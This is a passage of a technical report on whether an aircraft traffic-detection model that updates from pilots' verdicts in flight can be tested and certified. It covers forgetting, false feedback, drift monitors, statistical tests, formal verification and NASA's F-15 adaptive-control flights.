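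Verdicts might help to prevent collapse. Huzaifa and colleagues argue that occasional labels anchor the adaptation and reduce the build-up of errors. But even if the detector processes only one image a second, a pilot who gives 6 verdicts in a two-hour flight judges one image in 1,200, about a tenth of the rate that Huzaifa and colleagues tested. The encouraging tests of BiTTA, the method that learns from yes-or-no feedback, used only 150,000 images. At 54 tiles per image, the traffic detector would process that many tiles in about 46 minutes. It would match one of the 7.5-million-image runs in about 19 two-hour flights.

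### Forgetting

A model can also lose abilities even when all its training labels are correct. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a drone detector on three collections of thermal images, one after another. Nearly all the drones in the last collection were tiny or small, and none were large. After ordinary training on it, the detector had lost 90% of its performance on the first collection. Its ability to detect large drones fell almost to zero within one pass through the new images.

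The parameters as a whole had hardly moved. Their cosine similarity before and after this training was 0.987, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Nguyen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the ability to detect large drones decayed because the new images contained nothing to reinforce it. If so, a small total change in the parameters is weak evidence that an update is harmless. Updates from pilot feedback could similarly damage detection of large, nearby aircraft, which are the most urgent, if the software mostly asks pilots about distant, doubtful specks.

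Mixing 300 stored examples of different sizes into the new training roughly halved the loss. Choosing the examples at random within each size group worked at least as well as a more elaborate method, though Nguyen and colleagues ran each version only once and call the results preliminary. In an earlier stage, they penalised the detector when its outputs differed from those of a frozen copy, and it kept 95% of its performance on the first collection. They didn't test it without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed.

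*H2C* (2025) found forgetting in a model that predicts how road users will move. The model's miss rate on its first task rose by 28.76% after it learned later tasks.

In aviation, the discussion is still mostly theoretical. Barari and Barari (2025), in *Continual Learning Models in Aviation Systems*, call the field "underexplored but highly promising" and work through two imagined cases without experiments. In one, a model that diagnoses faults in CFM56 engines must learn about the newer LEAP-1A. They propose elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

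L = L_new + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, Fᵢ estimates how important that parameter was for the old engines, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the other case, a flight-routing model moves from North America to Europe and trains on stored North American flights along with new European ones.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that such penalties limit how far parameters move but don't provide a training signal for an ability that the new data never exercise. Mixing in old examples provides one, so it seems more promising for a traffic detector, though nobody appears to have tested either approach on pilots' verdicts.

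### Overfitting to one pilot, route or day

With six verdicts per flight, a model can easily learn peculiarities of the flight. Suppose a white water tower near the home airfield causes one false alert each time the aircraft passes, and the pilot correctly rejects it on 27% of flights. BiTTA's rejection memory holds 64 images and takes 41 flights to fill, so about 11 of the images would show the same tower. The update might teach the network to ignore narrow, upright white shapes, including a glider in a steep turn.

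Even approved models learn such shortcuts. Cima and colleagues show an aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a cone-shaped part. They also retell what they call a folklore story about a tank detector that learned to recognise the time of day. If a pilot rejects several alerts on one afternoon of low sun, the model could likewise learn to associate that light with rejected alerts.

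A pilot's habits or eyesight can have the same effect. Some pilots may reject correct alerts about drones they consider harmless, and others may have poor distance vision. If a pilot rejects 30% of real alerts and correctly rejects 90% of false ones, only 43% of the rejections are right. When one aircraft learns from one pilot, no other pilots' verdicts offset these errors.

Overfitting is hard to notice from the cockpit because the detector improves on the usual route. It shows up when the aircraft goes elsewhere, when another pilot flies it, or when the software tests the model on images from other places.

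### Suppressed alerts

A wrong rejection can suppress alerts for similar aircraft, as in the earlier case of the white glider mistaken for cloud, and later verdicts can't restore those alerts. If the glider scores 0.55, one rejection at the earlier step size of 0.5 lowers its score to 0.49, just below the alert threshold.

A wrong approval is easier to correct. If the pilot approves a false alert caused by a rock, similar rocks keep appearing on the display, and nine out of ten of the pilot's later answers about them will be right.

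If white gliders cause one alert per flight and the pilot has a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting each alert, the chance of at least one wrong rejection is about half after 23 flights. Approvals in the meantime would provide some protection by raising the gliders' scores, but the danger returns whenever a score drifts back toward the threshold.

The number of alerts would fall slightly, but traffic varies too much for this to be a useful sign. If alerts occur independently and average 20 per flight, their standard deviation is 4.5, far more than the one alert lost when the detector misses a glider. The share of rejections may even improve. If an update halves the number of real alerts and reduces the false ones from 4 to 1, rejections fall from 26% of verdicts to about 19%. The detector then appears better, although it misses half the aircraft it used to detect.

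Cima and colleagues note that missing a real aircraft may be more critical than a false alert. They also note that a missing detection is probably harder to explain than a detection, because there is no box to examine. The software can at least keep a record of weak detections that it didn't show. It could also display a few of them and ask the pilot about them, though this would cause some extra false alerts.

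### False feedback

Most false verdicts will probably be honest mistakes, which average 0.6 per flight in the example. These mistakes partly cancel out when they are scattered over many kinds of object, but they all push the model in the same direction when they concern one kind, such as gliders hidden by haze.

Someone could also poison the detector by deliberately giving false verdicts, or tampering with stored ones, to make it ignore certain aircraft. The overall rejection rate wouldn't reveal this if the person rejected alerts at the usual rate but chose the ones about real aircraft. Sources the person doesn't control, such as position reports from the other aircraft or images stored before the flight, are better evidence. They also help against honest mistakes, so a designer can use them without knowing the pilot's intentions.

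### Monitoring the images

An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the data reaching a model resemble the data its makers tested it on. For traffic detection, Cima and colleagues suggest starting with simple operating parameters such as height, speed, location and time of day. A monitor can also measure properties of the image, such as brightness, contrast and texture. It should measure them in separate parts of the image as well as the whole, because glare may wash out one corner while the average for the whole image looks normal.

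These measurements would probably flag fresh snow because of its brightness, but they could easily miss an unfamiliar air taxi against an ordinary sky. A more complex monitor could use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image differs from the autoencoder's training images.

No monitor can determine with certainty whether an image is unlike earlier data. A colour tile of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, so the monitor has to reduce it to a few features before comparing it with that data. It can therefore miss an unusual image whose features are ordinary, though unusual features do mean the image is unusual. A monitor that checks one image a second and wrongly flags 1% of familiar images would also raise 72 false alarms in a two-hour flight.

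Correcting the image may not solve the problem either. Cima and colleagues point out that software can brighten a dark image to the usual level without restoring the missing information. Updating the network may not help much. In tests by Shi and colleagues on small photographs in 200 categories, every adaptation method stayed below 5% accuracy on images with altered contrast, even with human labels. In conditions like these, a warning may be more useful than an update.

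Out-of-distribution monitors detect only world drift. They give the same image the same result before and after an update, even if the update badly damaged the model. Cima and colleagues also argue that a monitor cannot replace assurance of the model itself. Even a perfect monitor would only show when the detector fails, and a monitor that could recognise every missed aircraft would have to be at least as good at detecting aircraft as the detector itself.

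### Stored images and the frozen model

The aircraft can detect model drift by running the updated model on a fixed set of labelled images stored on board. Any difference in the results then comes from the model, not the images. A set of 300 tiles takes up about 236 megabytes uncompressed and needs as much computation as about six camera images, so the software could run this check after every update.

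Suppose the approved model detects the aircraft in 285 of the 300 tiles, and the updated model in 270. The updated model misses at least 15 aircraft that the approved model detected. Nguyen's experiment shows that the results need to be separated by size and type. If only 30 tiles contain large aircraft, the updated model could miss every large aircraft while the total score fell by 10 percentage points.

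The designer also has to keep these tiles separate from any old examples used in training, because the model could memorise those. And a reference set can't reveal whether the model copes with conditions it doesn't contain. (How many images an approval would need is a separate question.)

Another method is to run the frozen model beside the updated one during flight and count how often they disagree. Lim and colleagues use the disagreement rate to estimate how far conditions have moved from the training data. In a detector that learns from pilots' verdicts, however, a high rate could also mean that an update has damaged the model. If the updated model drops three alerts, it may have correctly learned to ignore three rocks or wrongly learned to ignore three gliders, and the disagreement rate would be the same in both cases.

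Which model gives the alert is more informative than how often the two disagree. If the frozen model gives an alert and the updated one doesn't, the software has found a case that pilot verdicts can no longer correct. It can record the images and check them against other evidence. The comparison takes about twice the computation and can't reveal aircraft that both models miss.

### Comparison with ADS-B

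ADS-B position reports from other aircraft provide evidence about missed aircraft that doesn't depend on either model. In the example, half of the roughly 17 aircraft per flight transmit, so the software can check about 8.4 of them. The software should use a report only when the aircraft is close enough and unobstructed, since otherwise it would count a miss against the detector for an aircraft that no camera could see.

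ADS-B can reveal a severe loss of recall within one flight. If recall falls from 95% to 50%, the detector misses half of the aircraft that transmit. A statistical test designed for a drop of this size would detect it after about four aircraft, or half a flight, and would give a false alarm about once every 17 flights. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% would take about 145 aircraft, or 17 flights. Because ADS-B covers only aircraft that transmit, a detector could miss every glider that doesn't and still pass.

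### A running test on verdicts

A CUSUM test (short for cumulative sum) adds up evidence for a change and gives an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the designer wants to know whether the detector's precision has fallen from 80% to 60%. With the pilot's 10% error rate, rejections would rise from 26% to 42% of verdicts. After each verdict, the software calculates

new S = max(0, S + ln[P(verdict at 60% precision) / P(verdict at 80% precision)]).

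Each rejection adds ln(0.42/0.26) = 0.48 to a running sum, and each approval adds ln(0.58/0.74) = −0.24. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long good period doesn't delay the response to a later decline.

If a pilot's six verdicts are reject, approve, reject, reject, approve and approve, the sum after each verdict is 0.48, 0.24, 0.72, 1.20, 0.95 and 0.71. The flight ends with slight evidence of a decline, which the software carries over to the next flight.

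At 60% precision, the average evidence per verdict is 0.42 × 0.48 − 0.58 × 0.24, or about 0.06, so reaching a threshold of 3 takes about 50 verdicts, or eight flights. (Allowing for the lower limit at zero shortens this to just under 40 verdicts.) If precision falls because of more false alerts, the pilot receives 27 alerts per flight instead of 20 and gives 8 verdicts, so the 50 verdicts arrive in about six flights.

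When nothing has changed, the test gives a false alarm about once every 400 verdicts, or 66 flights. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each making 100 flights a year, would have about 150 false alarms annually. If all the aircraft used the same frozen model, the manufacturer could combine their verdicts and collect 50 from just over eight flights on the same day. Once each aircraft has its own updated model, the manufacturer can still use the combined verdicts to detect a change in the world, but may miss a decline in a single model.

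An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. The annoyed pilot from the earlier example, who rejects 20% of real alerts and approves 5% of false ones, would reject 35% of all alerts even if the detector's precision stayed at 80%. The sum would then tend to rise slowly until it triggered an alarm. Someone would have to check the pilot's error rates before blaming the detector.

A lower threshold would speed up the test but make false alarms far more common. With a threshold of 1, the test would detect the decline after about 11 verdicts, or nearly two flights, and would give a false alarm every five flights. At the original threshold, a pilot who rejected all six alerts in a flight would raise the sum from zero to only 2.88. Many more false alerts could produce enough verdicts in one flight, but the pilot would notice them without a test. So verdicts alone can't reveal a decline like the one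 in the example during the flight in which it occurs.

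## Testing whether an updated model is still safe

A pilot's verdicts come too slowly to reveal most declines in a model's performance during a flight, so an updated model should pass a test before the pilot relies on it. How much testing it needs depends on how much of the evidence that the approved model is safe still applies to the updated one.

### What evidence carries over

Authorities accept conventional software mainly because of the process its developers followed, and they don't assign it a failure rate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes a version of DO-178 that set no numerical limits on software errors because no method for estimating them was trustworthy enough.

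A learned model has to come from a sound process too, but engineers also estimate its performance from data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA expects tests on independent data and a quantified limit on how much worse the model could do on new data. They also describe a compact neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. To agree with the FAA on how to show compliance at level D, the company submitted the network's design, its training data and process, and test results for the trained model. Updating the network in flight would make those test results out of date.

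Old results still apply where engineers can calculate what the update does to them. In the earlier example of a wrong rejection, the software lowered every object's log-odds by 0.15, so any aircraft that originally scored above 0.54 stays above the alert threshold of 0.50. Suppose the approved model detected 285 of 300 test aircraft, and 9 of those scored between 0.50 and 0.54. The updated model then detects 276, and engineers know this without running it. (For a single number that stays within a fixed range, they can also test both ends of the range.)

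This shortcut fails if the software changes parameters inside the network, because the effect then differs from image to image. The drone detector in Nguyen's experiment lost nearly all its ability to detect large drones even though its parameters had barely changed. Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers can't assume continuity in conventional software either, because failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from an excess of some measurable stress.

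### Counting hours without a failure

The most direct test is to fly the new version and wait for a serious failure, such as the detector no longer reporting aircraft and giving no warning. If this happens at a rate of p per hour, the chance of flying n hours without it is e^(−pn). Once that chance is down to 5%, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p. This takes

n = ln(1/0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

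hours. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000 hours, roughly the limit for a major failure on a large aeroplane, a version has to fly about 300,000 hours without failing. A single failure would raise this to about 470,000. The invented fleet of 100 aircraft flies 20,000 hours a year, so a frozen model would need 15 years. A model that changed after every verdict would keep the same parameters for only 20 minutes on average.

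Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by Bayesian reasoning. Someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure should give even odds of another t hours without one. After a two-hour flight without a failure, the odds are even that the next two hours will also be free of failures. Strong prior beliefs allow stronger claims, but those claims then rest mostly on the beliefs. In one of their examples, an engineer who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing essentially has to believe that figure before the test begins.

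Such tests are impractical for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from a record of improvements, as supporters of in-flight learning might want to do. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A learning model's failure probability also changes over time, and Butler and Finelli add that such systems need even more testing because engineers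 have to estimate the probability at each point in time.

Simulation has made long tests cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but point out that confidence then depends on the test equipment and on the "oracle" that judges each answer. For a traffic detector, engineers would also have to show that simulated gliders are as hard to see as real ones.

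### What earlier evidence can save

Engineers know something about an updated model before testing it, because it comes from one they have already tested. Conservative Bayesian methods let them use this knowledge by stating only the beliefs they can justify, then finding the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives such worst cases for the probability that software will continue to operate without failure. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses an old system's failure history to assess a replacement that people believe to be better.

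Suppose engineers are 95% sure that the approved model fails less than once in 100,000 hours, and 99% sure that an update hasn't made it worse. They can then be at least 94% sure that the updated model meets the same limit, without flying it at all. But if each further update takes away another percentage point, the guaranteed confidence falls to 85% after ten updates and to zero after 95 updates, or about 16 flights' worth.

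The 99% figure also needs support. Littlewood and Strigini write that "the potential increase in unreliability due to a bad fix is unbounded", and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. The engineers would then need the long test they wanted to avoid.

All these calculations become less reliable if failures tend to occur together. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations can, in the worst case, lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims". A hundred hours of flight over one valley in one summer provide much less evidence than a hundred hours spread across different places and seasons.

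### Comparing two versions

An update is probably more likely to reduce recall slightly than to stop the detector altogether. Suppose engineers test the approved and updated versions on separate sets of encounters with other aircraft. They want an 80% chance of noticing a fall in recall from p₁ to p₂, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Each version then needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

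encounters, where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For a fall from 95% to 93%, this is about 2,200. The invented aircraft meets 16.8 others per flight, so one version would need about 130 flights, more than a year's flying. Someone would also have to label every encounter, including those the detector missed.

If engineers run both versions on the same recorded images, they need far fewer encounters. Those that both versions detect, or both miss, don't help to tell the versions apart. Let b be the share that only the approved version detects and c the share that only the updated one detects. The number needed is then roughly

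n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c) / (b − c)².

| Detected only by the approved version | Detected only by the updated version | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0% | 390 |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 590 |
| 4.0% | 2.0% | 1,180 |
| 6.65% | 4.65% | 2,200 |

Recall falls by two percentage points in every row. In the last row, the two versions' misses are unrelated, and the only saving comes from testing both on the same 2,200 encounters. A small update should leave most answers unchanged, so the first two rows are more realistic.

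An aircraft could run this test during the flight. At ten tiles per encounter, 590 encounters take up 4.6 gigabytes, and running the updated network on them takes as much computation as processing about 110 camera images. The 300-tile check described earlier would be quicker, but even if each tile shows a different aircraft, it has only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a two-point fall.

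The 590 encounters are enough only to test overall recall. To detect the same drop in recall separately for gliders, drones, helicopters and large aeroplanes, engineers would need about 590 encounters with each. Failing to detect a drop also doesn't show that there was none, so to get an update approved, engineers should have to show that recall has dropped by no more than, say, two points. That takes a similar number of encounters.

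The stored images also come from earlier flights. If none of them include fresh snow, the test can't show whether the update makes the detector miss white gliders against snow.

### Why the pilot's verdicts can't test the update

The only labelled images from the new conditions may be those the pilot has just judged, but the software has already used them for the update. If the pilot wrongly rejects a correct detection of a glider and the update lowers the glider's score below the threshold, the updated model will miss the glider in that image. It would still pass a test on the image because the test treats the pilot's verdict as correct.

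The software could hold back half the verdicts for testing, but this would leave only three per flight for updating the model and three for testing it. Verdicts given after the update can't reveal alerts that the updated model has suppressed.

### Testing many small updates

Even a sound test lets errors through if the software uses it often enough. Suppose each update lowers recall by 0.1 percentage points, and the software compares each version with the one before. In 590 encounters, the new version misses on average about 0.6 more than the previous one, a difference too small for any test to distinguish from chance. After 20 updates, or just over three flights, recall has fallen from 95% to 93%, although every version passed. The software should therefore compare each version with the approved model, so that the test measures the total loss.

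Larger errors can pass a test by chance. With an update after every verdict, the invented fleet produces 60,000 versions a year. If 1% of the updates lower recall by two points, 600 a year are harmful, and a test that catches 80% of them misses 120. To miss only one a year on average, each test would need about 1,800 encounters instead of 590.

Rejecting bad updates creates another problem. If the software tries a slightly different update whenever one fails, and each harmful version has a 20% chance of passing on fresh encounters, one of five attempts will pass 67% of the time. Testing repeatedly on the same stored encounters also tends to select versions that suit those encounters. Statisticians can put a limit on this effect. With 95% confidence, the true miss rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

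√[ln(M / 0.05) / (2n)],

where M is the number of different versions that the test results could have led to. For one version and a margin of two percentage points, n is about 3,700. (This is more than in the paired test because the formula covers the worst case.) Each later pass or fail can double M. After the 60 tests of ten flights, M may be as large as 2⁶⁰, and the same margin takes 56,000 encounters. The real cost is probably lower, because few different histories are possible when nearly every update passes.

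Littlewood and Strigini discuss a slower form of stepwise improvement, in which engineers make one small change and leave it in operation until it has a convincing record. They don't consider even this a general solution. In some large software systems, the expected benefit of a fix eventually fell to zero, because a fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

### What EASA's MLEAP project found

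*Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, May 2024) reports on a two-year project that EASA commissioned to find practical ways of meeting the agency's objectives for machine learning. Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. They tried their methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of damage to aircraft, and networks that reproduce the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones.

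Their work on generalisation examined formulas like the one above, which put an upper bound on how much worse a model may do on new data. Some of these bounds were precise enough to be useful for networks of moderate size, but they were inconclusive for deep networks.

A crude calculation shows why the network's size matters. If engineers apply the formula to the training data, M must count every network that training could have produced. Ten million parameters with 256 possible values each allow 256^10,000,000 networks. Even with 1.2 million images, the size of Daedalean's collection, the formula gives a margin of 4.8, or 480 percentage points, so it sets no limit on the error. The bounds the project tested are more refined, but they have a similar problem.

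The MLEAP Consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. No tool it tested could isolate even some of these factors, and every method needed expert analysis. The consortium considers this difficulty inherent, because judging whether data are representative requires knowing the full range of conditions the model will encounter. Keeping the real proportions also trades off against including enough rare cases. Adding a handful of images from one snowy flight changes both the proportions and the number of rare cases, and no expert is available to judge the result when the update happens on board.

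The MLEAP Consortium recommends combining methods to check robustness. Statistical tests are the easiest to apply but can sample only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Field trials and expert judgement provide less confidence and may suit low-criticality applications. Formal methods give the strongest guarantees but often cover only a small range of inputs.

The project also proposed a step-by-step procedure for developing models through supervised training on the ground. The MLEAP Consortium suggests that others could extend it to models that learn in operation.

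### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a stated range, instead of testing examples. It expresses the network's calculations as constraints, and a solver searches for an input that makes the statement false. Many networks consist of units that output either zero or their input, and the solver may have to consider both cases for each unit. A network with 300 such units could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Solvers can usually rule out most of them early, but the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

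Abstract interpretation is faster. It calculates a range that is certain to contain each unit's output, then passes these ranges from layer to layer. The ranges can become much too wide. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x + (−x) is always 0, but simple range arithmetic gives anything from −2 to 2. The method may therefore fail to prove something that is true. (Numalis sells a tool based on abstract interpretation, so the consortium had a commercial interest in this area.)

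According to the MLEAP Consortium, engineers can currently prove mostly local properties, except for some models with few inputs. For a traffic detector, a local proof might show that changing the brightness of any pixels by up to 1% can't hide the glider in one stored tile. The proof wouldn't apply to another glider, or to the same glider seen from below. Engineers can't formally verify that the detector finds every glider within two miles, partly because nobody can define mathematically which images show a glider.

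Any update to the network's parameters also invalidates earlier proofs unless they allowed for the change. If a verdict arrived every 20 minutes and the onboard computer had to repeat a proof for one tile from each of 590 encounters, it would have about two seconds per proof. Nobody seems to have published proof times for a traffic detector's network, but two seconds is very little for a tile of 786,432 numbers.

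### Could assuring the learning rule replace testing each version?

Since no one can test every version in time, supporters of in-flight learning may reply that engineers should assure the rule that produces the versions. The FAA also expects the safety case for a learning model to address the learning itself. Engineers would have to define a set S of acceptable parameters and prove three things:

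1. The approved parameters are in S.
2. If the current parameters are in S, the next update keeps them there, whatever the camera records and whatever the pilot answers.
3. Every set of parameters in S gives acceptable performance throughout the operational design domain.

The first two proofs are feasible because conventional code can refuse any update that would leave S. The third is much harder because it concerns an enormous number of networks.

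A partial proof of safety is possible when only the last layer learns. If every object's feature vector has length 1 and the weights stay within a distance r of their approved values, no object's log-odds can change by more than r. Every test aircraft with log-odds above r therefore remains detected, so testing the approved model once gives a guaranteed minimum recall for all versions. But suppressing a rock that scores 0.70 requires changing its log-odds by at least 0.85, so r must be at least 0.85, and the guarantee then covers only aircraft that scored above 0.70. If 40 of the 285 detected test aircraft scored lower, the guaranteed recall is 82%, although the real recall might still be 95%.

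For updates to the whole network, the MLEAP Consortium considers formal methods unsuitable for proving that a training algorithm is stable, because the algorithm is probably too large, but it considers statistical methods suitable. Engineers could simulate many flights with different images and pilots, let the model learn on each, and test the result. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a process has succeeded in all n trials and nothing was known about it beforehand, the expected chance that the next trial succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, after 1,000 successful simulated flights, about 1 real flight in 1,000 should still be expected to produce an unacceptable model, or ten a year in the invented fleet. Claiming with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 simulated flights without an unacceptable model.

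Computers on the ground could run that many trials, but each trial should follow the model over many flights, because adaptation methods that worked well in short runs collapsed in long ones in the RDumb tests. The simulated pilots would also have to make the mistakes real pilots make, including repeated mistakes about the same kind of aircraft.

Littlewood and Strigini's rule also assumes that the next case belongs to the same population as the earlier ones. But learning in flight is mainly meant to handle conditions the engineers did not foresee, which their simulations are most likely to leave out. If engineers could simulate fresh snow and unfamiliar air taxis well enough to show that the learning rule is safe, they could add the same images to the training data, and the frozen model would need less updating in flight.

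## Limiting what an in-flight update can do

Engineers can't test every version of a model that learns in flight, but they can restrict what an update can do. NASA tried this in 2003 and 2006 on a modified F-15 fighter whose flight control system included neural networks that learned in flight. The networks received no camera images, but several of the project's restrictions would also suit a traffic detector, and the flights revealed drawbacks to some of them.

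### Learning in shadow mode on the F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project aimed to build a controller that could keep an aircraft flyable after damage or a jammed control surface. The first version relied on a network, trained on the ground, to supply numbers that describe how the aircraft responds, such as how strongly its nose pitches when the angle of attack changes. Williams explains in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that engineers had trained this network on data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones. They noticed the mistake only after the 1999 test flights, in which the aircraft handled poorly in pitch. When the project resumed in 2001, the team left the error in place to see whether a second network could detect it in flight.

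In the summer of 2003, software estimated the correct numbers from the aircraft's motion, and the second network learned the difference. The aircraft recorded these corrections and sent them to the control room, but its controller didn't use them, so in effect the network ran in shadow mode. The network also ignored any estimate that failed tests of its variance, information content and persistence.

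The software needed about four seconds of a 15-second automated manoeuvre to produce its first valid estimate. In two such manoeuvres, it corrected the main pitch number by 0.0025 and 0.0024, more than half the original value. Another estimate was less consistent, at 0.0017 and 0.0030. When the engineers put the corrections into a simulator, the predicted handling improved by more than two points on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which test pilots rate an aircraft from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

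Developers of a traffic detector could likewise introduce a known error by deliberately leaving snow out of the training data, then check whether a shadow copy learns to cope with it. They would keep labelled snow images on the ground, so they could tell a good correction from a bad one.

### What shadow mode would cost in the cockpit

Unlike in-flight updates, shadow mode still shows the pilot every alert from the approved model, including those the updated copy would suppress. If the copy wrongly learns to ignore white gliders, the pilot can still approve alerts about them, and the software can count those approvals against the copy.

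Suppose the copy in the invented flight has learned to ignore the rocks that cause all four false alerts. The pilot answers an average of 1.2 of these alerts per flight, so collecting three answers takes two or three flights. If all three are rejections and the pilot's errors are independent, the probability that the copy is right about the rocks rises from 20% to over 99%. But a pilot who mistakes one hazy glider for a rock may well make the same mistake about the next, so three rejections are weaker evidence than they would be if the errors were independent.

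Meanwhile the pilot gets no benefit from the update. The rocks keep causing alerts, and the aircraft needs enough computing power to run two networks on every image.

Shadow mode also can't show how pilots will behave once the system changes, because the copy's outputs are hidden from them. A pilot who receives fewer alerts may search the sky more or less carefully. This kind of interaction mattered a great deal on the F-15.

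### Letting the network act

In early 2006, the F-15 flew with a different network whose outputs did reach the controls. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe how it learned. A reference model, which engineers had written in advance, calculated how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick. The controller measured the difference between this and the actual response, and the network adjusted its weights 80 times a second to reduce it. Leaving out a damping term that helped to keep the weights small, the rule was

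change in weight = −G × error × input × time step,

where G sets the speed of learning.

The network consisted of three weighted sums, for pitch, roll and yaw, with 23 weights in total. Engineers limited the size of each weight and added dead zones so that the network learned nothing from small errors. They set the dead-zone threshold at 120% of the errors they observed while flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator.

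*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes the safety monitors for an improved version of the network. The network ran on a single processor without a backup, and the engineers mainly feared a hardover, a sudden and sustained command that pushes a control surface far to one side. Their original monitor returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws if a quantity such as acceleration or angle of attack passed a limit. In a simulated hardover, the monitor switched the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

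The team therefore added a monitor that watched the network's commands instead of the aircraft's motion. This "floating limiter" surrounds the command with a slowly moving window, inside which the command may change as fast as the control surfaces can move. A command that keeps pushing in one direction soon reaches the edge of the window, where the limiter slows it and stops the learning. If the command keeps pushing for another tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the conventional control laws take over. In the same simulated hardover, acceleration peaked at about 2.3 g.

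Before flying a manoeuvre, the team simulated it with a hardover at a different moment in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They flew it only if the load on the airframe stayed within 80% of its design limit in every run, or if further analysis cleared it. In some simulations of the largest failures, the limiter was too strict and switched the network off moments after the network engaged.

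### What the 2006 flights showed

In the 2006 tests, the flight computer froze the left half of the horizontal tail to simulate a failure. Pulling the stick back then produced half the usual pitching force and rolled the aircraft. Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how precisely they could hold their position. Without the simulated failure, both gave a rating of 2.

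| Tail surface frozen at | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| 2 degrees from normal | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| 4 degrees from normal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement. Pitch control generally got better, and in one case the network cut the unwanted roll by 30%. But in two of the three tests with Pilot B, the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll as the pilot tried to correct it.

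The engineers traced the problem to one weight, which fed the aircraft's roll into its pitch control. A larger value for another weight would have fixed the problem, and they could find no drawback to that value. The network never learned that value because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even while the aircraft was oscillating. A third weight repeatedly reached its limit, which may have kept pitch control from improving further. So the dead zone, and perhaps the weight limit, also blocked some of the learning the aircraft needed. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond to the oscillation, but might have made it too sensitive.

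The pilots were learning too. Pilot A's rating for the same failure improved from 5 to 3 between two flights without any help from the network. The pilots had also unknowingly begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll, which may have changed what the network learned. Tests of a learning traffic detector would face the same difficulty, because a pilot who has seen the same rock five times will recognise it sooner whether or not the detector has changed.

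### Why control errors teach better than verdicts

The F-15's network had much better information to learn from than a pilot's verdicts. At 80 readings a second, a two-hour flight would provide 576,000 measurements of the error, compared with six verdicts in the invented flight. Each measurement also gives the error's direction and size. A rejected alert shows only that the pilot thought the output was wrong, and about three in ten rejections are mistaken.

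More importantly, a controller that learns something wrong usually produces errors that its sensors can measure. If a weight makes the nose rise too far, the next readings show it, and the network can correct the weight within seconds. But a detector that has wrongly learned to ignore gliders produces no alerts about them, so the pilot has none to reject. The F-15's designers could also prove that the tracking error and the weights would stay within bounds. That proof depends on equations for how an aircraft moves, and nobody has comparable equations for what a glider looks like against snow.

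Even with these advantages, the network made one pilot's task harder in two of three tests. That is discouraging for a detector that has millions of parameters and receives only six verdicts per flight.

### Monitors with a simpler fallback

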